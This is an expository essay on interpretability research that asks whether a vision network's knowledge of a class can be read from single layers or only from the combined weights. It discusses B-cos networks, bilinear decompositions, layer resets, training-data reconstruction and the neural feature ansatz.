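Class A's picture is (1, 1, 1, 0). After discriminative relaxation, an ordinary classifier could recognise the class from the second pixel alone, with the weights (0, 1, 0, 0). In a B-cos unit with B = 2, these weights give an output of 1 × 0.58 = 0.58. Weights in the direction of the whole picture give 1.73 × 1 = 1.73, the largest output possible for this input. These whole-picture weights also give an output of 0.77 for class B's picture, but raising B to 5 reduces this to 0.23 and leaves the output for class A unchanged.

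Each unit's output is at most the length of its input, and it reaches this limit only if the unit's weights point in the same direction as the input. A network of stacked units can therefore reach its highest possible class score only if the units in every layer reach their limits. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss computed separately for each class score, so the network has to produce a high score for the correct class, whereas ordinary training only requires that score to be higher than the others.

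For a given image, the cosine factors are fixed numbers. Multiplying each unit's weights by its factor and then multiplying the layers together gives one matrix, W(x). The networks have no biases, so W(x)x equals the class scores exactly. In an ordinary network, biases can contribute much of the class scores, and the templates leave that contribution out.

### What a B-cos picture contains

A row of W(x) displayed in colour usually looks like the object in the photograph. Böhle and colleagues make the colour display possible by giving the network six colour values per pixel, the usual three and their complements. They show only the pixels that contribute positively to the score and make pixels with small weights transparent, so the display itself removes some of the clutter.

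The template's likeness to the photograph is weak evidence that the network has stored the object's appearance, because the units reach their maximum by matching the input, and a perfectly aligned template would be a copy of the photograph. But the template should still depend on the class. To test this, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class's score came from the photograph of that class. An even spread would give 11%.

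Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran this test on many ImageNet networks in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. They tested the transformers (ViTs) on 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread would give 25%.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos accuracy | Contribution from the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% |
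| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 74.0% |

So the matrices select evidence for the right class, which guided backpropagation largely failed to do. The loss of accuracy is small for many convolutional networks and for the larger transformers, but considerable for ViT-Tiny and for ConvNeXt, whose usual training recipe engineers had carefully tuned for the original design. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues reported that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run.

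Higher values of B make the pictures clearer but eventually reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network that keeps the larger of two B-cos outputs at each unit reached 93.8% with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5.

Removing the biases didn't always stop networks from using something like them. Some B-cos networks used the edge of the image, which is present in every photograph, to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The templates accurately showed this computation, so they highlighted the edge of the photograph instead of the object. Böhle and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the target values in training so that very low scores for the wrong classes were rewarded less. Even when the product of the weights is exact, its readability therefore depends on the solution that training finds.

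Later papers build on this design. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) uses it to generate images, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends it to networks that process graphs. *FaCT* (2025) uses the exact linear map to calculate how much each concept inside a network contributes to a class score, and to display the concept in the image. In all of these, each map still applies to only one input.

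### Multiplying two linear maps

The weights of bilinear layers can be combined without choosing an input. An ordinary layer applies a ReLU to each inner product, while each unit in a bilinear layer computes two inner products, w · x and v · x, and multiplies them. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn the weights of such a layer into pictures.

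Multiplying out (w · x)(v · x) gives one term for every pair of inputs. The term for inputs i and j is wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ, so the numbers wᵢvⱼ form a square matrix, wvᵀ. A class score is a weighted sum of the units, which means that we can add up their matrices with the same weights. If the class gives unit a the weight u_a, then

Q = Σ u_a w_a v_aᵀ and the class score is xᵀQx

where the sum runs over all units. Q contains everything the network knows about the class, and we can calculate it without an image. Two more steps make it readable:

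1. Replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose. The score stays the same because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the new matrix, the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning. For a symmetric matrix, we can choose them to be perpendicular and of length 1. Call them e₁, e₂ and so on, and call the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

The class score is then

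λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ⋯

Each eigenvector has one number per input pixel, so we can display it as a picture. The score rises when the input image matches a picture with a positive eigenvalue, and falls when the image matches one with a negative eigenvalue.

In a ReLU network, the two-pixel edge detector needed two templates, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A bilinear unit with w = v = (1, −1) computes (p − q)², which is 49 for both (9, 2) and (2, 9). Its matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One eigenvalue is 2, with the eigenvector (0.71, −0.71), and the other is 0. Because squaring ignores the sign, this eigenvector is a single picture that describes the unit for all images.

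A unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes pq, the product of the two pixel values, which is large when both pixels are bright. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue ½, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −½. For the image (3, 2), the first eigenvector contributes 6.25 and the second −0.25, for a total of 6. Neither w nor v shows which patterns raise the unit's output and which lower it.

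Without biases, the layer gives the same score to x and −x, so it can't distinguish a pattern from its negative. Adding a constant 1 as an extra input solves this, because products with the constant are linear terms, which change sign when x does.

### Testing the eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on images of clothing. The first linear layer turns pixels into features, so the researchers multiplied the eigenvectors by that layer's weights to get pictures. For a digit, the leading picture resembled either the whole digit or one of its characteristic strokes. The first two positive pictures for 5 showed its top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two showed the lower part. The negative pictures included a curve at the top right that would turn the 5 into another digit. For clothing, the pictures mostly showed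 important edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but a few were enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

Recognisable pictures can mislead, so a task with a known answer is a useful check. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on such a task, an existing puzzle for interpretability researchers in which a classifier has to say whether an image resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The network's leading eigenvector was a picture of that 1, and it was enough on its own to do the task. They couldn't apply the method to the puzzle's original network because it wasn't bilinear.

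Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to calculate patterns that made the network misclassify images they were added to. They derived the patterns from the weights, without running the network, and these patterns worked better than scrambled versions. This shows that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

As with robust classifiers, the pictures depend on how the network was trained. When no random noise was added to the training images, the eigenvectors contained isolated pixels near the edge that had happened to be useful in training. Adding more noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

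### Three bilinear layers

Each stacked bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can multiply up to eight inputs together. With 256 features, the full table of weights for one class would have 256⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, so we can't write it down and decompose it directly.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to decompose the whole network without building this table. There is no ReLU between the layers, so Dooms and colleagues can insert a matrix R and its inverse, as in a linear network. They use this freedom to choose the most convenient description:

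1. Starting at the image, they change each layer so that its outputs use perpendicular directions of equal strength, and pass the matrix that undoes this change up to the next layer.
2. Starting at the class scores, they calculate which directions between each pair of layers matter most to the whole network, and line up the features with those directions.
3. They remove the directions that hardly matter.

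They tried this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a network with three bilinear layers between two linear ones. Removing about 70% of the feature dimensions didn't reduce accuracy. They also compared their method with one that decomposes each layer separately. The table shows roughly how many dimensions each method found to be in use at the four connections between layers, counting from the image:

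| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| The whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

This is good evidence for Patel and colleagues' warning about inspecting layers separately. A layer's own weights don't show which of its outputs the later layers use, so a method that examines only that layer finds complexity that has little effect on the network's answer.

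After the decomposition, the first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of their strength was in products with the constant, which only add features together. Dooms and colleagues therefore took the leading eigenvector for each class from the last bilinear layer and traced it back to the pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers. The ten resulting pictures are recognisable as the digits 0 to 9.

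These pictures come closest to what Patel and colleagues described, because they belong to classes, combine the weights of all layers and don't depend on an input image. But they are approximations, because tracing them back ignores the nonlinear part of the first two layers. The method works here because those layers are nearly linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

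The leading picture also doesn't determine by itself how the network classifies an image. For one 3 that looked rather like a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect was a feature for 9. The network still classified the image as a 3, by a small margin, because many weaker features lowered the score for 9.

Depth also adds little to this network's accuracy:

| Bilinear or ReLU layers | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
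|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

In *Deep Interpretable Models*, by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, one bilinear layer is only 1.6 points less accurate on SVHN than three. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can interpret a network that really needs its depth, although a web page about the work describes SVHN as a task that single-layer models can't solve.

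The decomposition's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of features per layer, and its memory use grows with the third power. Doubling the number of features makes the decomposition take 16 times as long. With 4,096 features instead of 256, a single layer's table would have about 69 billion entries.

### Size and dependence on the input

The three designs differ in what we need before we can look at the product:

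| Design | Does the picture depend on an input? | Largest image test |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer sparse coding | No | Three layers, MNIST |
| B-cos networks | Yes | ViT-Large and ResNet-152, ImageNet |
| Bilinear, all layers decomposed | No | Three layers with 256 features, SVHN |

The two designs whose combined weights don't depend on an input are more informative about what a network has stored about horses, because a horse in their templates couldn't have come from an input photograph. But neither design has produced a picture of a horse, only of digits. B-cos networks can recognise horses in photographs, but we need a photograph to compute the template, so the horse it shows may come largely from that photograph.

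Bilinear layers work in larger models. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear language models with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. A bilinear model needed about 6% more data than the usual design to do equally well, but no more computing time. However, they studied these models one layer at a time instead of decomposing them as a whole. They chose which outputs to explain using sparse autoencoders, which learn from the model's responses to text, so the method was no longer independent of data.

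### Do ordinary networks have the same structure?

Some results suggest that ordinary networks aren't very different from these designs. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary ReLU network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1, biases and unrestricted weights. They took trained networks, set B to 2, removed the biases and continued training. For ResNet-18, the contribution from the correct photograph rose from 21.4% to 87.6%, and accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5%. After one pass through the training data, the pictures already resembled those of B-cos networks.

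Arya and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may be closer to interpretable ones than researchers had thought. This is plausible because training from existing weights was usually much faster than starting again. But one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million photographs, so the weights have plenty of opportunity to change. The conversion can also reduce accuracy. For a more thoroughly trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

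*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the weights of ordinary trained networks already align meaningfully with their inputs. Its method keeps the network unchanged but softens the backward calculation to approximate an average of the linear maps for similar inputs. This average could well show a pattern that noise hides in any single map. But guided backpropagation also changes the backward calculation, and it produced clear pictures that came mostly from the photograph. Alignment with the input could come from the network's weights or from the photograph, so the method needs tests of whether its pictures change when the class or the weights do.

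Many language models use gated layers, which are similar to bilinear layers. Both multiply two linear maps, but a gated layer first applies a smooth function to one of them. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens (pieces of text). Its final loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion. So the function can be removed from a trained model with a modest increase in loss, but we could then decompose only the converted model's weights, not the original's.

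An exact description of an unconverted model still depends on the input. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a bilinear layer can be described exactly by its weights alone, but the TensorLens method describes a whole ordinary transformer with a table of numbers that changes with the input.

Finding readable combined weights in a B-cos or bilinear network doesn't show that ordinary training produces them too. Before the conversion, ResNet-18 recognised nearly as many photographs as afterwards, but most of the positive evidence in its combined weights came from the wrong parts of the grid, so a network can recognise objects well without readable combined weights.

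## Is class knowledge really spread over all layers, or can one layer be read in context?

A network may need all its layers to recognise a horse even if most of them have learned nothing about horses. Evidence that all layers take part in recognition therefore does not by itself show that knowledge of the class is spread over them.

### Decoding each layer

In the decoding experiment described earlier, a linear classifier could recover an object's identity more easily with each layer, while information about the nuisances rose and then fell. Patel and colleagues call this strong evidence that depth is necessary, and add that more complicated nuisances require more layers.

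But the pixels already contain everything about the object that the later layers can use. A layer can only rearrange this information to make it easier for a linear classifier to use, which may not require any class knowledge in the layer.

Suppose the task is to separate two-pixel images with an edge, such as (9, 2) and (2, 9), from images without one, such as (5, 5) and (6, 6). No linear classifier can do this from the pixels, because both pairs have the same average, (5.5, 5.5). The first layer of the earlier edge detector turns the first two images into (7, 0) and (0, 7), and the other two into (0, 0). A linear classifier can now solve the task by adding the two numbers. Decoding accuracy therefore jumps at this layer, although its filters would suit many other tasks.

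The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that several layers contribute to recognition. It can't show which layers' weights are specific to a class.

### Undoing the training of one layer

A more direct test is to remove what a single layer has learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights, left the other layers unchanged, and measured the error without retraining. They also tried replacing the layer's weights with new random ones. They call a layer "critical" if the network then fails and "ambient" if the error barely changes.

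Their first network classified handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 256 units and a final classifier. Replacing any one layer's trained weights with new random ones made the network do no better than guessing. When a layer was instead reset to the weights it had before training, only the first layer proved critical. Resetting any other layer caused little loss, even in the final classifier, which has one row of weights for each digit.

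The starting weights are random numbers set before the network saw any digit, so the restored rows contain no knowledge of digits. They still work because the layers below have learned features that suit them. By contrast, in Babaiee and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-50, the lower layers stayed fixed and a new final classifier learned to use those layers' features. The features and the rows have to match, but training can change either one to fit the other.

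New random weights in one layer fail because the other layers have adapted to that layer's original weights. This is similar to swapping the bar and dot filters in the four-pixel example.

A layer can therefore be necessary for the product of the weights without containing any knowledge of the classes. We have to include the random layer to compute the template for a 7, and a different random layer would give a different template. This fits the claim that no layer alone determines an object's image, but it contradicts the claim that every layer holds part of what the network has learned.

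Which layers are critical depends on the network and the task. On digits, wider networks had more robust upper layers, but this trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task. VGG networks also had their critical layers near the input, but had more of them. ResNets, which are built from several stages of blocks, had critical layers throughout.

The table shows ResNet error rates for every block except the first in each stage, which has a different kind of connection around it.

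| Network and dataset | Normal | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

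Resetting one block of ResNet-152 raised its ImageNet error by only 0.7 points on average. In the smaller ResNet-50, the average rise was 3.8 points, with large differences between blocks.

For the "never trained" column, Zhang and colleagues kept all these blocks at their random starting weights and trained the rest of the network around them. In ResNet-152, this left 46 of the 50 blocks untrained, yet the ImageNet error rose by only 4 points. Removing the blocks raised it by nearly 10 points, so untrained layers can still help the network.

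But resetting one block at a time can understate what the blocks have learned together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of a deep network at once, the network performed badly. They could reset about half without such a drop if they chose the blocks better, for example by taking every other one.

Suppose, for example, that each of 20 blocks adds 1 to the lead of "horse" over "deer". Resetting one block leaves a lead of 19, so the answer is still correct, but resetting all 20 leaves no lead. The results for ResNets are therefore compatible with knowledge spread thinly over many blocks. They rule out only the stronger claim that recognition depends on what each individual layer has learned.

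Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without two common techniques, batch normalisation and weight decay (which keeps weights small), so the errors are high. With both, ResNet-50's ImageNet error falls to 25.0%, and the division into critical and ambient layers remains clear.

### Recovering training images from the weights

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovered training images from the weights of small classifiers, which is evidence that a network's weights can contain pictures.

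Their method relies on a theorem about networks that have trained for a very long time on two classes. It covers ReLU networks without skip connections and with no biases above the first layer. Up to a scale factor, the weights of such a network approach

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(xᵢ)

- θ is the list of all the weights in all layers.
- xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on its class.
- Φ is the network's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other.
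- ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights, not the pixels.
- λᵢ is zero or positive. It can be positive only for the training images closest to the boundary between the classes.

In a linear classifier, the gradient of a class's score with respect to its weights is the input image, so the template is a weighted sum of training images. This also explains the two-headed horse. We can't recover the separate images from such a sum, because (1, 1), for example, could be (1, 0) + (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5).

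A deep network provides many more equations. The main network in these experiments had three fully connected layers with about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. The 500 training images had about 1.5 million pixel values in total. Haim and colleagues started from 1,000 random images and adjusted them, along with their λ values, until the right side of the formula came close to the actual weights. They repeated this 100 times with different settings and identified the successes by comparing the results with the real training images.

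The method recovered dozens of slightly noisy but clearly recognisable photographs and digits. Each of the 1,000 units in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so Haim and colleagues also displayed each unit's weights as a picture. At most three or four of these pictures resembled a training image. Activity maximisation produced only blurry or noisy images of the classes.

In this comparison on the same network, the weights of all layers together revealed far more about the images than a display of one layer did, which supports Patel and colleagues.

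### One trained layer can hold all the images

The formula holds for each layer's weights separately, so it doesn't show that the images are spread over all the layers. The other layers appear in it only because we need them to calculate the gradient.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer has fixed random weights and turns an image x into a long list of features φ(x). The second layer computes the score as the inner product of φ(x) with its trained weights. If these weights start at zero, training makes them a weighted sum of the lists φ(xᵢ) for the training images. Their method searches for a set of images whose lists can add up to the trained weights.

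The network could fit all the labels of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks with about 100 trained weights. Reconstruction began to work at about 307,200 weights, one for each pixel value in the training set. With ten times as many weights, it recovered all 100 photographs almost unchanged, though in some runs a few appeared as negatives.

Everything this network had learned about frogs and trucks was in its second layer. But nobody could turn that layer's weights into pictures without the random first layer. The experiment supports the claim that no layer alone determines an image, but it also shows that all of a network's learned knowledge can be in a single layer.

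Iurada and colleagues also reconstructed images from networks with all layers trained. They searched for images that explained the change in the last layer's weights, using the trained lower layers to calculate the features. This requires knowing the last layer's starting weights, which an outsider would not normally have.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, recovered larger photographs in a similar two-step way. They trained a small classifier on the outputs of a large, fixed vision network. They reconstructed lists of 768 features from the small classifier's weights, then searched for images that would make the large network produce these lists. This search didn't work well for CLIP, so they used an image generator, which adds its own information about how things look.

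### Which networks give up their images

Reconstruction has succeeded mainly for small networks and small training sets:

| Work | Network | Training images | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Three fully connected layers, two classes | 500 | Dozens |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Three fully connected layers, ten classes | 500 | 101 |
| Oz and colleagues | Two fully connected layers on top of a fixed network | 100 | Many, with varying accuracy |
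| Iurada and colleagues | Two very wide fully connected layers | 100 | All |
| Iurada and colleagues | Residual networks with many weights in the last layer | 10 | All |

Haim and colleagues failed to reconstruct training images from convolutional networks. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues succeeded with a network of one convolutional and two fully connected layers by training it with weight decay. They also recovered some images from a fully connected network trained on 5,000 images. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), methods based on this formula still work only for simple models, mostly fully connected ones, and training sets of up to a few thousand examples.

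Size is probably a basic obstacle to recovering the training images from a network's weights. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs contain about 193 billion pixel values. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has about 28 million weights, or one for every 7,000 pixel values. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering a whole training set is impossible when a network has far fewer weights than the set has pixel values, although the network might still memorise some unusual images.

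The recovered pictures also depend on what the search assumes. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that infinitely many other sets of images can satisfy the equations that Haim and colleagues used. For example, if two training images have the same label and switch on the same units, a suitable blend of the two can replace them. A single image can also be split into two that differ from it in opposite directions.

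Haim and colleagues had excluded many such alternatives by penalising pixel values outside the normal range. In Refael and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less about this range, so the weights constrain the images but don't always determine them.

Finally, remembering particular photographs is different from knowing what horses look like. Buzaglo and colleagues compared two networks trained on 500 images each. They reconstructed 101 recognisable training images from the ten-class network, which classified only 32% of new images correctly, and 40 from the two-class network, which classified 77% correctly. The tasks aren't equally hard, but the ten-class network has clearly memorised many photographs without learning much about their classes. Reconstruction is therefore good evidence that weights can hold pictures, but weaker evidence about how they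 hold the appearance of a class.

### Reading a layer with names on both sides

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, make the strongest case for reading layers one at a time. They agree that a hidden layer's weights mean little in isolation, and they think researchers have neglected these weights for lack of the context needed to read them.

They compare a network to a compiled computer program, in which the weights are the instructions and the units' outputs are the variables. A reader of such a program has to work out what each variable represents and name it before the instructions start to make sense.

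To put a unit's weights in context, Voss and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a unit to explain.
2. Find the input channels to which it gives the largest weights.
3. Use activity maximisation to make a picture of what each of these channels responds to, and another of what the chosen unit responds to.
4. Display each channel's grid of weights between the two pictures.

A reader can then describe a grid like those in LeNet's second layer in terms of named parts, for example "this unit responds to a curve on the left and is inhibited by one on the right".

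One of their examples is a unit that responds to cars. For each position in its filter, they used activity maximisation to find a picture for the combination of input channels given by the weights at that position. The pictures for the upper positions showed windows, and those for the lower positions showed wheels. The unit therefore responds to windows above wheels, and this arrangement is in the weights of one layer.

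A simplified version shows how such a filter works. Suppose it has two positions, one above the other, and two input channels:

| Position | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −1 |
| Lower | −1 | 1 |

If the window channel responds with 3 at the top and the wheel channel with 2 at the bottom, the unit's value is 5. If the car is upside down, the value is −5, and the ReLU turns it into 0. We can read this from four numbers, without multiplying out any lower layers.

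The example also fits the Deep Rendering Model, where each level builds its parts from smaller ones. One layer holds the arrangement of windows and wheels, and the layers below hold the look of a wheel. On this account, knowledge of cars is spread over several layers, but each holds a different, readable part of it, so looking at single layers would not be fruitless.

### Multiplying only a few layers

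Sometimes the important relationship is between units two or more layers apart. For these cases, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of adjacent layers to get "expanded weights", leaving out the nonlinear steps or replacing each with its closest linear approximation. The result is essentially the weighted sum of filters that Lee and colleagues used in the late 2000s.

One unit in InceptionV1, for instance, detects a black-and-white area in the centre of its patch. Its largest inputs are units that distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying by the layer below shows that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre.

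Expanded weights are also useful where the network squeezes many channels into a few. The units in such a narrow layer often respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to name. Multiplying the weights into and out of the layer lets researchers skip these units and directly connect the units on either side, which are easier to understand.

The method fails in the same way as the weighted sum did for the two-pixel edge detector. InceptionV1 has units that detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. Fine texture on the left excites such a unit through one path and inhibits it through another. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights, the two effects cancelled, and texture appeared to make no difference. In such cases they suggest looking at the gradient for particular images, which again gives templates that depend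 on the input.

So even supporters of reading single layers sometimes need to multiply weights across layers. But they multiply two or three layers to answer a specific question, and the result describes one unit in terms of other units rather than pixels.

### How much depends on the names

We can learn about cars from the weights in the car example only if the labels "windows" and "wheels" are right. If we swap the labels, the same four weights describe an upside-down car. Such labels usually come from activity maximisation, which can produce misleading pictures, as Geirhos and colleagues showed with their feather unit.

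Activity maximisation also uses all the layers below a unit. The context that makes one layer readable is therefore a summary of the lower layers, in which one picture replaces each channel's full calculation. This supports the claim that no layer alone determines an object's image. Naming a unit does not involve the layers above it.

Researchers can also look at the photographs that excite a unit most, or study its responses to carefully varied images. Voss and colleagues mention such deeper investigations as an alternative to activity maximisation. These methods make the names given to units more reliable, but a unit's responses still depend on the layers below.

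The picture of the car unit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search that produces it uses the same weights it is supposed to explain, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. A better test would be to predict from the weights how the unit responds to photographs with the windows and wheels rearranged, and then compare the prediction with its actual responses.

Voss and colleagues present selected examples and don't measure how many of a network's units they can explain this way. They also say the method is hard to scale. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. Each unit also has a long tail of small weights, which researchers usually ignore because there are too many to examine, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these weights matter. Their examples show that inspecting a single layer can work, but not how often it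 does.

### A trace of the whole network in one layer

Other research suggests that one layer's weights can reveal something about the whole network even without names. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) compared two tables of numbers, each with one row and one column per pixel value.

The first table is WᵀW, where W contains the first layer's weights. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one pixel value's squared weights across all units. The other entries show which pixels the units tend to use together.

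The second table, the average gradient outer product, describes the whole network. It is computed from the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which in a ReLU network is the input-dependent template. Multiplying every pair of the gradient's entries gives a square table for each training image, and the second table is the average of these over all the training images. It shows which changes to an image affect the score most.

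Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes the two tables proportional. They call this the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is an assumption tested by its consequences.

The two-pixel edge detector satisfies it exactly. Its filters are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so WᵀW has the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The network's templates are also (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the entries of either template in pairs gives a table with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the average table is half of WᵀW. Averaging the templates would give (0, 0), the blank picture that made the weighted sum useless. The pattern survives in the table because the signs cancel when we multiply pairs of entries.

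In fully connected networks trained on celebrity portraits, the two tables had a correlation of 0.970 to 0.998 on four tasks, including detecting a smile or a necktie. Across 121 tasks with other types of data, the median correlation was above 0.85.

For a higher layer, the second table uses the gradient with respect to that layer's inputs, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) explains. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) uses the same definition to measure the match at each layer. A higher layer's weights therefore partly reflect what that layer and the ones above it do, but what its inputs mean still depends on the layers below.

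### What the trace reveals

The diagonal of WᵀW can be displayed as a picture. For a network that detects glasses, it shows the outline of glasses, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues unexpectedly found that for one that detects lipstick, it highlights the eyes. To check this, they gave everyone in the test portraits the same lips, which lowered the lipstick network's accuracy of 90.79% by only 3.66 points. Giving everyone the same eyes instead lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly better than guessing.

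This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that examining one layer is fruitless. The first layer's weights, displayed alone, revealed a surprising fact about the whole network, which a separate test confirmed. The result also weakens the claim that no layer's filters look like an object, at least for fully connected networks, although the outline comes from all the filters together rather than any single one.

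But the picture shows only which pixels affect the network's response, not the pattern it responds to. Squaring the weights removes their signs, so bright glasses and dark glasses would give the same diagonal. In a convolutional network, WᵀW covers only a small patch, so it can't show a whole face. The table also doesn't show which class a pattern belongs to. Swapping the templates of classes A and B from the four-pixel example in a linear network leaves the average gradient outer product unchanged.

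### Why one layer resembles the whole

The match has a simple explanation in linear networks. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of a two-layer network, so that the full product is J = W₂W₁. Suppose the layers are "balanced", meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Then

JᵀJ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

The first layer's table is therefore the square root of the whole network's table.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this result to any number of layers L. The first layer's table is the L-th root of the whole network's table. For example, if each of three layers has a single weight of 2, the product is 8. The whole network's table is 8² = 64, and its cube root is 4, the square of the first weight. Balanced layers stay balanced if the training steps are extremely small, and weight decay gradually balances layers that don't start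 that way.

In such a network, the full product is spread over the layers, but the first layer contains its main directions and so has a version of the whole pattern instead of a separate piece of it. This version still doesn't determine which template belongs to which class.

The rule can fail for ReLU networks. Tansley and colleagues describe a network that computes max(0, p) + max(0, q) for two pixels whose values are equally likely to be positive or negative. Its filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW has these same rows. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each for a quarter of the images, and the average table has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). No power of this table is proportional to WᵀW.

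The whole network responds most strongly when both pixels change together, but the first layer's table doesn't show this. The cosine similarity between the two tables is still 0.89, so a similarity this high in a trained network doesn't guarantee that the first layer reflects everything important.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative to the ansatz that applies to any weight matrix in a network trained with weight decay. Tansley and colleagues note that this alternative follows from the conditions that weights must satisfy at the end of training. Each training step changes a layer's weights according to the inputs from the layers below and the error signal from the layers above. Every trained layer therefore contains some information about the rest of the network, even if we can't always extract it.

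### Components that cross layers

Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes all the weights of a trained network as a sum of components. Each component can include weights from several layers, so the method doesn't treat the layer as the natural unit of analysis. It looks for components that are as simple as possible, only a few of which matter for any one input.

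In the four-pixel network, for example, one component could consist of the filter for a bar on the left and that unit's weight for class A. It spans both layers but leaves out most of the weights in each.

The first tests used toy models whose workings the researchers already knew, including one with mechanisms that crossed layers. The tests show that such mechanisms can exist and that a method can find them, but not how an image classifier stores the appearance of a horse. If the classifier stored it in mechanisms that cross layers, a single layer would contain only part of it, and the product of all the weights would mix it with much that has nothing to do with horses.
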